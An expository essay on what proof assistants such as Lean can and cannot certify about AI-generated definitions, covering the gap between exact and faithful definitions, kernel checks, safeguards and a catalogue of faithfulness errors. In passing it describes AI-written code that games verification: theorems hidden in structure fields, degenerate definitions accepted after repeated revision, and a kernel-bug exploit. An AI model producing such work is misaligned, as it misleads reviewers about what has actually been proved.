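# Exact but unfaithful: what proof assistants can and cannot check about machine-written definitions

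## Formal definitions and the notions they are meant to capture

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematics. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, which has a fixed grammar and fixed rules of inference, and the program checks every step against those rules. Early twentieth-century logicians showed that such languages can express ordinary mathematics. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (Avigad, 2023) dates the first proof assistants to about 1970. Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq (formerly Coq) are among the established ones, but most mathematicians who use a proof assistant now use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft.

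The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that makes the final check of every definition and proof. Most of the rest of the program helps people, and lately AI systems, write definitions and proofs that the kernel will accept. Users also build libraries so that they don't have to start from the axioms each time. Lean's main library is Mathlib, and human experts review all contributions before they are added. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors.

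A definition introduces a word and fixes what it applies to. A statement is a claim, true or false, that uses words already defined, and a proof is a series of steps that establishes a statement. Lean's syntax keeps the three separate. A definition begins with the keyword `def`. A theorem begins with `theorem` and a name, followed by a colon, the statement, the sign `:=` and the proof (Abramov, 2025, *The Math Is Haunted*). A user who doesn't have a proof yet can write `sorry` in its place and continue working.

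In conversation, mathematicians call both a statement and its proof "a theorem", which does no harm until a machine is involved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The theorem concerns positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 refute the claim. The statement still compiles, which means that Lean accepts it as well formed, but a proof of it would not. A reader who hears that a result "has a Lean proof" has to ask what statement was proved. By the same post's count, about 38 of the roughly 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI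 had never claimed that it did.

People used to write all proof-assistant code by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres, took about 20 work-years. Autoformalization is the use of an AI system to translate mathematical prose into a proof assistant's language, and Hales calls it a practical reality as of 2026. In September 2025, people still had to step in whenever Math Inc.'s system got stuck on the prime number theorem. A year later, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had generated in 11 days. Mathematicians with ordinary subscriptions can now use the technique too. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) recalls that in February 2026 autoformalizing a paper was hard and the resulting code was extremely poor, but that by November more than a dozen colleagues in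 the same field had verified their papers this way. Taylor uses the term "semi-autoformalization" only for work in which a person guides the definitions and statements and leaves the rest to the model.

### An exact definition of the wrong notion

A false statement at least resists proof. A definition is neither true nor false, so a faulty one can sit in a library and cause no failure anywhere. Take the sentence "n is prime if every divisor of n is 1 or n", which is roughly how many people remember the notion from school. In Lean it takes one line:

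```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d : Nat, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
```

The word `Prop` marks `IsPrime n` as a claim about the number n. The rest states the condition that every natural number d that divides n is either 1 or n. The number 7 satisfies this condition, because its only divisors are 1 and 7. The numbers 6 and 0 do not, because 2 divides 6 and every number divides 0. The number 1 does satisfy it, because its only divisor is 1, so 1 is prime under this definition.

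The definition's only mistake is that it counts 1 as a prime. It agrees with the standard notion for every number from 2 upwards. Lean has no logical reason to reject it, because it determines whether each n counts as prime and cannot introduce a contradiction, since it only names an expression that Lean's language could already form.

Lean's home page gives a correct definition under the same name, in which a prime is a number n with `1 < n` such that no k strictly between 1 and n divides n. The page then states the theorem that every number larger than 1 has a prime factor. This theorem would still be provable with the faulty definition, and far more easily, because 1 would be a prime factor of every number. The comment above the correct definition describes a prime as "a number larger than 1 with no trivial divisors". The trivial divisors of a number are 1 and the number itself, so the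 comment, taken literally, leaves no primes; the word should be "nontrivial". Lean ignores comments when it checks code, so a mismatch between the English and the formal text does not affect whether the page's code compiles, whichever of the two is wrong.

The intended notion is the concept that a person has in mind, or that a text describes, before anyone writes it formally. The formal definition is the expression that stands for it in the proof assistant. A definition is exact when it has fixed rules of use, so that what follows from it is a matter of logic alone. It is faithful when it means the same as the intended notion. Like the one-line "prime", a definition can be exact but unfaithful.

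### Tarski's two demands

The logician Alfred Tarski faced the same gap when he set out to define truth. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (1944), he asked for a definition that is "materially adequate and formally correct". He wanted it to "catch hold of the actual meaning of an old notion" rather than attach a familiar word to a new one.

Formal correctness concerns the language in which the definition is written. Specifying that language requires listing the terms left undefined, giving rules for introducing new terms, saying which expressions are sentences, and stating the axioms and rules of inference. Lean fixes all of this in advance, and a definition that breaks the rules does not compile.

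Material adequacy concerns the old notion, and here Tarski found an ingenious test. Anyone who uses "true" in the classical sense will grant that the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. On the left of that equivalence stands the name of a sentence, on the right the sentence itself. Every sentence of the language yields an equivalence of the same form:

(T) X is true if, and only if, p

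where p is the sentence and X is its name. Tarski counts a definition of truth as adequate if all these equivalences follow from it. Each of them is a partial definition, which explains what the truth of one sentence consists in, and the full definition has to cover them all.

This makes much of the question of adequacy, but not all of it, a matter of proof, since one can check whether the equivalences follow. Tarski arrives at the test by reflecting on Aristotle's remark that to say of what is that it is, is true, and by appealing to what "seems clear" about snow. A reader with another conception of truth would have no reason to accept the test. Tarski also says that the problem has a rigorous solution only for languages with an exactly specified structure. For everyday language, he says, one can only substitute an exact language that diverges from it "as little as possible", and he offers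 no way to measure the divergence.

### Carnap's four criteria

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, described the general problem in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (Carnap 1950; Czech version, *O explikaci*). He used the term explication for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that can serve in its place. Carnap argued that ordinary scientific problems have exact terms in both the question and the answer, whereas explication starts from a concept that is inexact and would not need explicating otherwise. Nobody can therefore decide in an exact way whether a proposed explication is right, only whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals.

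That does not excuse a careless start. Carnap wants the old concept made as clear as possible beforehand, with examples of uses that are meant and uses that are not: "salt" as in the kitchen, say, as opposed to the chemist's wide sense. Philosophers, he complains, ask what causality or justice is and set about answering before they have done this. Once it is done, a proposal has four requirements to meet:

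- Similarity: in most cases where people have used the old concept, they can use the new one. Close similarity is unnecessary, and Carnap permits considerable differences.
- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept, for instance a definition, have an exact form that ties it into a system of scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps in formulating many general statements, which are empirical laws in the sciences and theorems in logic.
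- Simplicity: the new concept is as simple as the other requirements allow.

Carnap's example is the word "fish", which once meant roughly an animal that lives in water and so covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap calls *piscis*, for cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and breathe through gills. On Carnap's view, people who had called whales fish had made no factual mistake, and the zoologists had changed a rule of language. They changed it because the animals under the new concept have far more in common, which allows more general laws, and this fruitfulness outweighed similarity to the old concept. All four criteria are matters of degree, as Brun (2015) stresses in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, and several different replacements for one concept can be adequate.

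Carnap's requirements overlap with Tarski's. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, match exactness and simplicity with Tarski's formal correctness, and similarity with his material adequacy. They regard fruitfulness as Carnap's real addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* adds that similarity is the only one of the four requirements that relates the new concept to the old one, which matters a good deal for proof assistants.

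### What the certificate leaves open

When Lean accepts a definition, it certifies exactness, and to a degree that Carnap could hardly have asked to exceed. Simplicity is easy to judge from the code, and on that score the faulty "prime" beats the correct one, since it has one condition fewer. Fruitfulness is partly within the machine's reach. Lean can check each theorem that someone proves with a definition, although whether the theorems are worth having is for mathematicians to judge. (They would soon be unhappy with a prime 1, which spoils the rule that every number breaks up into primes in only one way.)

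A kernel cannot check similarity because it works entirely inside the formal system, which contains the new definition but not the notion it is meant to capture. The philosopher Howard Stein, quoted in De Benedetto's *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology* (2023), put the underlying point in Carnap's own later terms. The new concept belongs to a formal framework and the old one to a way of talking outside it, so any question about how they are related is external to the framework.

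Dutilh Novaes and Reck say that a new concept overgenerates when it takes in too much and undergenerates when it takes in too little. Whether such a difference is a mistake depends on whether it serves the purpose at hand, and very little on its size. The faulty "prime" overgenerates by exactly one number and is still a blunder, although *piscis* succeeds with a much larger difference from "fish". The line of code does not show whether its author let 1 in by choice or by oversight.

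Autoformalization also sets a stricter standard than Carnap did. A system that translates a textbook should reproduce the textbook's concepts faithfully, not improve them, so the "considerable differences" Carnap allowed would count as errors. In mathematics, the intended notion is usually sharp enough to determine whether a definition is faithful. For example, a textbook's definition of "prime" settles whether 1 is prime in that textbook. Carnap's doubt about exact decisions still applies in full to notions such as causality and justice.

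*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) reviews 81 papers and builds the same division into its definition of the task. It proposes that a formalization must be well formed, valid, and equivalent in meaning to its source by some criterion E. Because informal language is ambiguous, E is hard to spell out, so the paper adds a validation criterion V, which a computer can apply but which only approximates E. A formalization can therefore satisfy V and still differ from its source in a way that matters under E.

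A competent reader can spot the fault in a one-line definition of "prime" within a minute. Avigad wrote in 2023 that for elementary statements the match with the informal theorem is seldom a worry, but that statements resting on complex machinery need a careful audit. A definition takes its meaning partly from its dependencies, the other definitions it uses, and a reader has to follow these down to something already trusted. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, according to the Xena post. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math announced as formally proved in October 2026, the relevant definitions fill around 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. They include the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases of the classification, and in mid-November the post's author had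 yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. All these lines compile, but so does the faulty definition of "prime", so readers need another way to tell whether a machine-written definition means what it should.

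## What a proof assistant certifies about a definition

A definition has to pass several stages before Lean accepts it, and each stage catches a different kind of fault. The one-line definition of "prime" that lets in the number 1 gets through all of them:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d : Nat, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
```

### From text to kernel

Parsing turns the line into a tree that shows which symbols belong together. A missing bracket or misspelt keyword stops the process at this stage. Users can extend Lean's grammar with their own notation, so the same symbol can mean different things in different files.

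Elaboration then fills in what the writer left out. Every expression in Lean has a type, the kind of thing it stands for: 7 has the type `Nat` of natural numbers, and `7 ∣ n` has the type `Prop` of claims. The sign `∣` has different meanings for natural numbers and integers, and Lean uses the types of d and n to choose between them. If the writer replaces `Nat` with `Int` in both places, the line still compiles. But −1 divides every integer, so the condition now requires −1 to equal 1 or n, and the only "prime" left is −1. Everyone who checks a definition depends on elaboration, because people exchange source text and elaborate it on their own machines, as a 2016 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation points out for Rocq.

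Type checking checks that the parts of a definition fit together. The sign `∨` joins two claims, so `d = 1 ∨ n` is an error because n is a number. Type checking also rules out paradoxes. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves, which is an element of itself exactly when it is not. Hales explains that such an expression is a syntax error in type theory.

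Recursive definitions, which use the new term in its own definition, need a further check. In the slides of a talk, de Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, defines the sum of the numbers up to n this way:

```
def sum (n : Nat) : Nat := if n = 0 then 0 else n + sum (n-1)
```

Each call passes on a smaller number, so the computation reaches 0 and stops. Lean must establish this before accepting the definition. It rejects `def f (n : Nat) : Nat := f n + 1`, where f calls itself with the same n forever. If Lean accepted this definition as an equation, f(0) would equal f(0) + 1, and subtracting f(0) from both sides would give 0 = 1.

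An inductive type is a type that a user defines by listing the ways to build its elements. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. Some lists are dangerous:

```
inductive Liar where
  | mk : (Liar → False) → Liar
```

`False` has no proof, so a proof of `Liar → False` shows that `Liar` has no elements. The constructor `mk` turns any such proof into an element of `Liar`. If `Liar` had an element, it would have been built from a proof that `Liar` has none, which is a contradiction. So `Liar` is empty, but `mk` can turn the proof of this into an element of `Liar`, which is also a contradiction. Lean prevents this by rejecting any constructor that takes an argument whose type has the new type to the left of an arrow.

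The kernel receives the fully spelled-out result and checks it again. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a checker, describes the kernel's core tasks as inferring types, reducing expressions by computation, deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition, and checking inductive types. The parser and the pretty printer, which turns formal expressions back into readable text, are outside the kernel.

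HOL Light, a proof assistant by John Harrison, has a much smaller kernel. Wiedijk (2011), in *Stateless HOL*, counts 394 lines of actual code and prints the function that handles definitions. The user submits an equation c = t, where c is the name being defined and t is the expression it will stand for. The function requires that c is new, that t has no free variables (letters that nothing in t introduces), and that every type variable in t also appears in the type of c. It then returns c = t as a theorem, without considering what c is for.

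### Eliminability and conservativeness

The conditions in HOL Light's kernel are there to make definitions meet two classical requirements. Logicians usually credit these requirements to Stanisław Leśniewski, although, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz may have stated them first.

Eliminability means that one can always replace the new term with old ones. For example, "7 is prime" becomes "every number that divides 7 is 1 or 7", and "d divides 7" becomes in turn "7 is d times some number". But if someone adds a constant k and stipulates only that k is greater than 5, "k is even" can't be translated into the old terms, because the stipulation doesn't settle which number k is.

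Conservativeness means that adding the definition makes nothing new provable in the old language. If a statement that doesn't contain the word "prime" can be proved using the definition of "prime", it can also be proved without that definition. The constant k fails the other requirement but meets this one, because any proof that relies on k can use 6 instead, as long as its conclusion doesn't mention k.

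The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives an example of an illegitimate definition:

G(x) means that x > y and x < 10

The definition uses the letter y without introducing it. If the definition holds for every y, then 5 is a G when y is 3 and not a G when y is 7. These results contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1, which belongs to the old language. HOL Light rejects this definition because it bans free variables, and Lean rejects it too.

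A plain definition that meets the conditions cannot introduce a contradiction. Suppose c = t is such a definition, with c new and absent from t, and some proof using c ends in 0 = 1. We can replace c with t throughout the proof. The defining equation becomes t = t, which is always true. The other steps remain valid because they used nothing else about c, and the last line is unchanged because it doesn't contain c. This gives a proof of 0 = 1 without the definition, so the system was already inconsistent.

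The argument fails if c is not new. If a user of HOL Light could define X as 0, undo that, and define X as 1, then X = 0 and X = 1 would both be theorems, and 0 = 1 would follow. HOL Light therefore did not let users undo a definition. Wiedijk built a version that allows this by making the definition part of the constant's internal name, so that the two Xs count as different constants.

An axiom escapes the argument altogether. Lean accepts this line:

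```
axiom all_prime : ∀ n : Nat, IsPrime n
```

The kernel checks that the axiom `all_prime` is a well-formed claim and then treats it as proved. But 6 is not prime under the definition, so `False` can now be proved, and so can every other statement. Unlike a definition, an axiom supplies no expression t that can replace its name, and the user who adds one is solely responsible for its truth.

### A contradiction in Isabelle's definitions

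Isabelle/HOL, the main version of Isabelle, has definitions that are not plain in this sense. It supports overloading, the use of one sign for several operations, as when + adds both numbers and matrices. A user can declare a constant first and define it later, one type at a time, and in the meantime other definitions can already refer to it. In 2014 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu discovered that this allowed a vicious circle. Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, give a version with three steps:

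1. Declare a constant c without fixing its type.
2. Define a type τ whose elements are the truth value True and the truth value of c, where c is taken as a claim.
3. Define c, taken as a claim, as "τ does not have exactly one element".

If c is true, τ contains only True, so it has exactly one element and c is false. If c is false, τ contains both True and False, so it has two elements and c is true. Isabelle accepted all three steps and then a short proof of False, although nobody had added an axiom. The definitions of c and τ depend on each other, so replacing the new terms with old ones would never end.

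Isabelle already checked for circular definitions. Steven Obua had found years earlier that the 2005 version left overloaded definitions almost entirely unchecked, and Makarius Wenzel's remedy had been in the kernel since 2007. Wenzel's check followed the dependencies of constants on other constants but missed those that ran through types. Kunčar and Popescu's repair follows both. It requires that every chain of dependencies ends and that no two definitions of a constant overlap, and they proved that any collection of definitions meeting these conditions is consistent if the underlying logic is. Isabelle2016 includes a patch based on this work. Kunčar and Popescu call consistency a "crucial, but rather weak property", and have since proved the stronger result that one can compile every definition out of a proof, leaving a proof in pure HOL.

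Besides the problem in Isabelle, Kunčar and Popescu mention an error in the termination checker of Coq (now Rocq) that went unnoticed for 17 years. The error produced a contradiction when combined with a common extra axiom.

### Axioms, empty definitions and misleading notation

Even if the checker has no faults, what it certifies depends on the axioms. The substitution argument shows that a definition adds no contradiction, but it doesn't show that the axioms are free of one. There is good reason to think Lean's axioms are consistent, though no absolute proof. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showing that a dialect of the type theory behind Lean can be translated into standard set theory with additional axioms about very large sets (inaccessible cardinals). Someone who trusts that set theory has grounds to trust the logic of such a system.

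A consistent definition can also apply to nothing:

```
def IsLargest (n : Nat) : Prop := ∀ m : Nat, m ≤ n
```

`IsLargest` defines a largest natural number as one that is at least as great as every other. The definition is eliminable and conservative, but no number satisfies it. Lean can therefore prove both that every largest number is prime and that no largest number is prime. Both theorems are vacuous, meaning they hold only because nothing meets their condition. Isabelle/HOL requires a proof that a new type has at least one element, but it doesn't require a proof that anything satisfies a new property like `IsLargest`. Lean also allows empty types.

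The reader may also misread what is on the screen. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, observed that people read a formula as a string of characters while the checker works on a tree, so someone who doesn't understand how the two are related cannot rely on anything the checker reports. Freek Wiedijk later gave the name "Pollack-inconsistency" to a failure of this kind. As the survey *QED at Large* (2020) summarises it, Wiedijk argued that a proof assistant should always be able to parse the formulas it prints, and demonstrated that current systems fall short to some extent. The modified HOL Light is a neat example. After a user has defined X as 0, undone that and defined X as 1, the system prints both theorems:

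```
|- X = 0
|- X = 1
```

The logic is sound, even though these look contradictory. The two Xs are different constants displayed with the same letter, and the system will not derive 0 = 1 from them. Wiedijk remarks that one may ask how much difference that makes in practice.

The problem persists. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) aims to print terms so that Isabelle reads them back as the same terms, and reports that an empty list prints as `[]` even when the user has specified the type of its elements. In Lean, custom notation is a particular hazard. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends carefully checking a theorem's statement and all the definitions behind it if there is doubt that the theorem means what it appears to mean. It also notes that some external checkers can print the statement in a raw form unaffected by the source file's notation.

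### Pollack's two questions

In a paper published in a 1998 book, Pollack imagines someone who receives a few computer files with the words "here is a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem". Pollack says the recipient has two questions to answer. "Is it a theorem?" asks whether the files contain a correct derivation in the formal system. "What theorem is it?" asks whether the derived statement really is Fermat's Last Theorem.

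A machine can answer "Is it a theorem?" if one trusts the machine. Pollack advises rechecking the proof with a simple program that only verifies each step against the rules. Such a program can be short enough for a person to read and understand, even when the formal proof is too long for that. Other readers can recheck the proof with their own checkers, and confidence grows much as it does when many mathematicians read an ordinary proof.

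No machine can answer "What theorem is it?", because that means comparing a formal statement with an informal one. A person has to read the statement, its dependencies and any outstanding assumptions, but not the rest of the files. Pollack thought this was no harder than checking what a theorem says in a journal article, since the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem hardly differs from the informal one. He also expected mathematicians to build shared libraries whose basic definitions would earn trust through wide use. Mathlib has largely done this, but an AI-generated library that nobody has read has not earned that trust.

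For a definition, "Is it a theorem?" becomes "Does it obey the rules?", and "What theorem is it?" becomes "Which notion does it capture?" All of the proof assistant's checks, from the parser to the kernel, concern whether the definition obeys the rules.

### The Lean kernel bug of 2026

A proof assistant can even be wrong about whether code follows its rules. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's code contained no `sorry` and Lean accepted it, but it exploited a bug in the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. De Moura wrote a post-mortem, which skybrian,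 a user of the forum Tildes, quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug was in the kernel's checks on inductive types. An inductive type can take parameters, as "list of X" takes X, and can occur nested inside another inductive type. To handle the nesting, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If no constructor mentioned a parameter, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for that parameter. A nonsensical expression there could lead to a proof of `False`. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because elaboration catches the bad expression. Kumar's code had to pass the declaration directly to the kernel with a metaprogram, a program that generates Lean code. De Moura describes the bug as an implementation error that does not affect Lean's underlying theory.

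It was the second such bug within a week. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note of July 22, reports a fix for another bug that let a metaprogram obtain a proof of `False`. Patrick Hulin found that bug with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Safeguards

Lean's developers offer several checks beyond the kernel's. The simplest is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The three standard axioms are `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. An unfinished proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`, even if the `sorry` is in another file, and an added axiom such as `all_prime` appears under its own name.

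Independent checkers follow Pollack's advice. Chris Bailey wrote one, nanoda, in Rust. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another, written in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib, takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official kernel, and comes with a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. Lean4Lean also had the July bug, because its treatment of inductive types copies the official kernel's. Nanoda did not, but Kumar's code got past a week-old version of it through an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, but that users need current versions of both.

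Comparator checks proofs whose authors may be trying to cheat. The user writes a challenge file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and another person or an AI system supplies a solution file. According to the tool's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and checks that everything the statement refers to is the same in both, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the result. It can also run nanoda, though the sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, leaves that off. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release note for the July 28 fix, warns that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator.

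All of these checks depend on the formal statement having the intended meaning. According to Lean's manual, the axiom listing is a sufficient check only if one believes that the formal statement matches its informal meaning, and Comparator's check likewise depends on the statement in the challenge file being correct. Comparator does reduce how much a person has to read, because someone who has studied the challenge file and its imports need not worry that the solution has quietly changed a definition. But it cannot fix a flawed challenge. In an example from de Moura's slides, the challenge leaves a number called `large` undefined and requires only that it be greater than 37. A solution may define `large` as 38 or as a million and be valid either way, whatever number the challenger had in mind.

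The faulty "prime" would pass all of these safeguards. With that definition, Lean can prove that every natural number has a prime factor. The proof needs no extra axioms, and a correct independent checker would accept it. So would Comparator, if the challenge file contained the same definition. Under the usual definition of a prime, the theorem is false because 1 has no prime factor, and a reader who remembers that could suspect the faulty definition without looking at it.

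## How a well-formed definition misses its target

The faulty definition of "prime" admits one number too many because its author forgot a condition. Definitions and statements can go wrong in many other ways. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, identified 28 categories of error in about 2,000 formal statements that did not match their informal sources. Some errors change the mathematics itself, such as by swapping the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". Others misstate the conditions under which a claim holds, and a few come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, sorted 110 mismatches from real Lean projects into five broad categories. The most common, a wrong domain or premise, appears in 48 of the 110. Five faults are especially relevant to definitions.

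### Values for things that do not exist

A function in Lean has to return a value of the right type for every input. Ordinary mathematics leaves 2/0 undefined, but Lean defines it as 0. Likewise, 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers, and the real square root of −1 is 0. These default values save work because nobody has to prove that a denominator is nonzero before writing a fraction, but they can also change what a formula means. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found several exercises in two Lean problem collections whose meaning had changed because subtraction stops at 0.

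A definition can use a default value in place of an object that does not exist. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) constructed an example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. A textbook author takes an equation with a parameter n and defines n₀ as the least natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n₀ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x + y − n = 0, then x = n and y = 0 is a solution for every n, so n₀ does not exist, and neither does r.

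A Lean translation compiles anyway. Its core, with simplified names, is:

```
noncomputable def n₀ : Nat := sInf {n : Nat | NoSolution n}
noncomputable def r : Rat := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
```

The word `noncomputable` means that Lean doesn't require a program that calculates the value. `sInf` returns the least element of a nonempty set of natural numbers, and 0 for the empty set. So n₀ is 0, r is 1, and Lean proves the identity at once. Bastounis and colleagues wrote this translation themselves rather than finding it in an AI system's output. But when an AI system keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, nothing in that process rules out this translation.

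A more careful author could use Mathlib's `Nat.find`, which also returns the least number with a given property but requires a proof that such a number exists. In this example there is no such proof, so the definition would not compile. The author has to supply the proof because no program can decide in general whether an equation of this kind has a solution.

### The wrong domain

Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook uses the letter F for either the real or the complex numbers, and many of its exercises apply to both. One of these concerns an inner product space V, a space in which vectors have lengths and angles. ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, includes a Lean version of this exercise that allows V to be only a complex space. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its leading example. A proof of the Lean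 version would be valid, but nobody could apply the theorem to a real space such as ordinary three-dimensional space. The corrected version replaces `ℂ` with a variable `𝔽` and the condition `RCLike 𝔽`, which covers both cases.

The error is hard to see because the exercise itself does not specify what kind of numbers V uses. The textbook sets that convention earlier, and nothing in the Lean code looks wrong to a reader who doesn't know it. ProofNet released the complex version as the reference answer, and the error was found only when other experts revised the benchmark.

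### A condition one step out of place

FormalSLT is a Lean project on statistical learning theory. One of its theorems concerns a sequence of random quantities, which one can picture as a player's gains in a betting game. Let X_k be the gain in round k, and let F_k be everything known just before that round. The source theorem that Qiu and colleagues matched to the code makes two assumptions:

- X_k becomes known by the start of round k + 1. In technical terms, X_k is measurable with respect to F_{k+1}.
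- The game is fair, so the expected gain given what is known beforehand is zero: E[X_k | F_k] = 0.

An earlier version of the code had F_k in place of F_{k+1} in the measurability condition. This meant that the player knew the gain X_k before the round began. The expected value of a known quantity is that quantity, so E[X_k | F_k] = X_k. Fairness makes the left side zero, so X_k = 0 in every round with probability one. The theorem was meant to cover random games, but under this definition it applied only to games in which no money changes hands.

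Neither condition is odd in itself. Many textbooks number their rounds so that F_k already includes the outcome of round k, and under that convention the code's measurability condition would be right. Those textbooks then state fairness in terms of the next gain, as E[X_{k+1} | F_k] = 0. The code combined one convention for measurability with the other for fairness. The two conditions are consistent, since a game with no gains satisfies both, so checking only that the theorem applied to something would not have revealed the mistake. The project's developers eventually corrected it in a change titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS".

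A definition can also leave out a condition. One paper that OpenAI released in 2026 requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, an object built from points, edges and triangles. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the accompanying Lean code omits this requirement.

### Theorems inside definitions

A definition can pick out the right object and still take for granted something that needed a proof. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe how AI agents under their supervision formalized a long proof in quantum complexity theory. The paper being formalized describes an operator, a Laplacian, as a sum over the edges of a graph, and equates it with a matrix expression. An early Lean draft defined the operator as the matrix expression, so the equation held by definition and needed no proof. The operator was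 the right one, since the equation is true, but nothing in the code connected it with the edges of the graph. The corrected version defines the operator as the sum and proves the equation.

Structures offer another hiding place. A structure in Lean bundles several components, called fields, into one object, and a field can be a claim. Mathlib's groups work this way: a group consists of a set, an operation and proofs of the group laws. That is legitimate, because the laws are what define a group. But a user can put any claim in a field, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number larger than 2 is the sum of two primes:

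```
def Goldbach : Prop :=
  ∀ n : Nat, n > 2 → n % 2 = 0 →
    ∃ p q : Nat, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q

structure NumberWorld where
  goldbach : Goldbach

theorem goldbach_holds (w : NumberWorld) : Goldbach := w.goldbach
```

All of this compiles. The definition at the top states the conjecture without proving it. The theorem at the bottom has a valid proof, which takes an object `w` of type `NumberWorld` and returns its only field. Nobody has supplied such an object, and constructing one would require proving the conjecture. The command `#print axioms` gives no warning because the assumption is a field of a structure, not an axiom.

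*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which AI agents translated 26 textbooks into Lean. The agents' instructions list both tricks as cheating. Whatever the textbook calls a theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma must be a separate Lean theorem with its own proof, never a field, and no theorem may be written as a definition of type `Prop`, like `Goldbach` above. These tricks need not be intended to deceive. In Lu and colleagues' project, one lemma was meant to construct a certain quantum measurement, but an early version assumed that a measurement with the right properties existed. Such an assumption can be a useful stopgap while work continues, as long as someone later removes it.

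Taking a theorem as a definition does no harm if someone also proves the original definition as a theorem. Richard Stanley's notes on combinatorics define q-binomial coefficients, a generalization of the numbers in Pascal's triangle, as quotients and then derive a recurrence for them. Meta's code defines them by the recurrence. Expert reviewers pointed out the change, but the code also contains a theorem relating the recurrence to the quotient, so a reader can still recover the definition in the notes.

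### Reassuring names

Lean doesn't use the English meaning of a name, so a definition may contain much less than its name suggests. A reader who sees `IsPrime` in a theorem will still probably assume that it means "is prime".

An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v for which Av = λv for some number λ. The zero vector is excluded because it satisfies this equation for every matrix and every λ. The same expert review found a predicate in Meta's code, `IsEigenvectorYoung`, that required only the equation and allowed v to be zero. This makes the predicate vacuous, since the zero vector counts as an eigenvector of any matrix with, say, λ = 17.

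A predicate can also be vacuous because nothing satisfies it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem about a sequence W whose smallest period is N. The Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below N be a period of W. But shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counted as a period. No positive N could meet the requirement, so the hypotheses contradicted each other and the theorem was vacuous.

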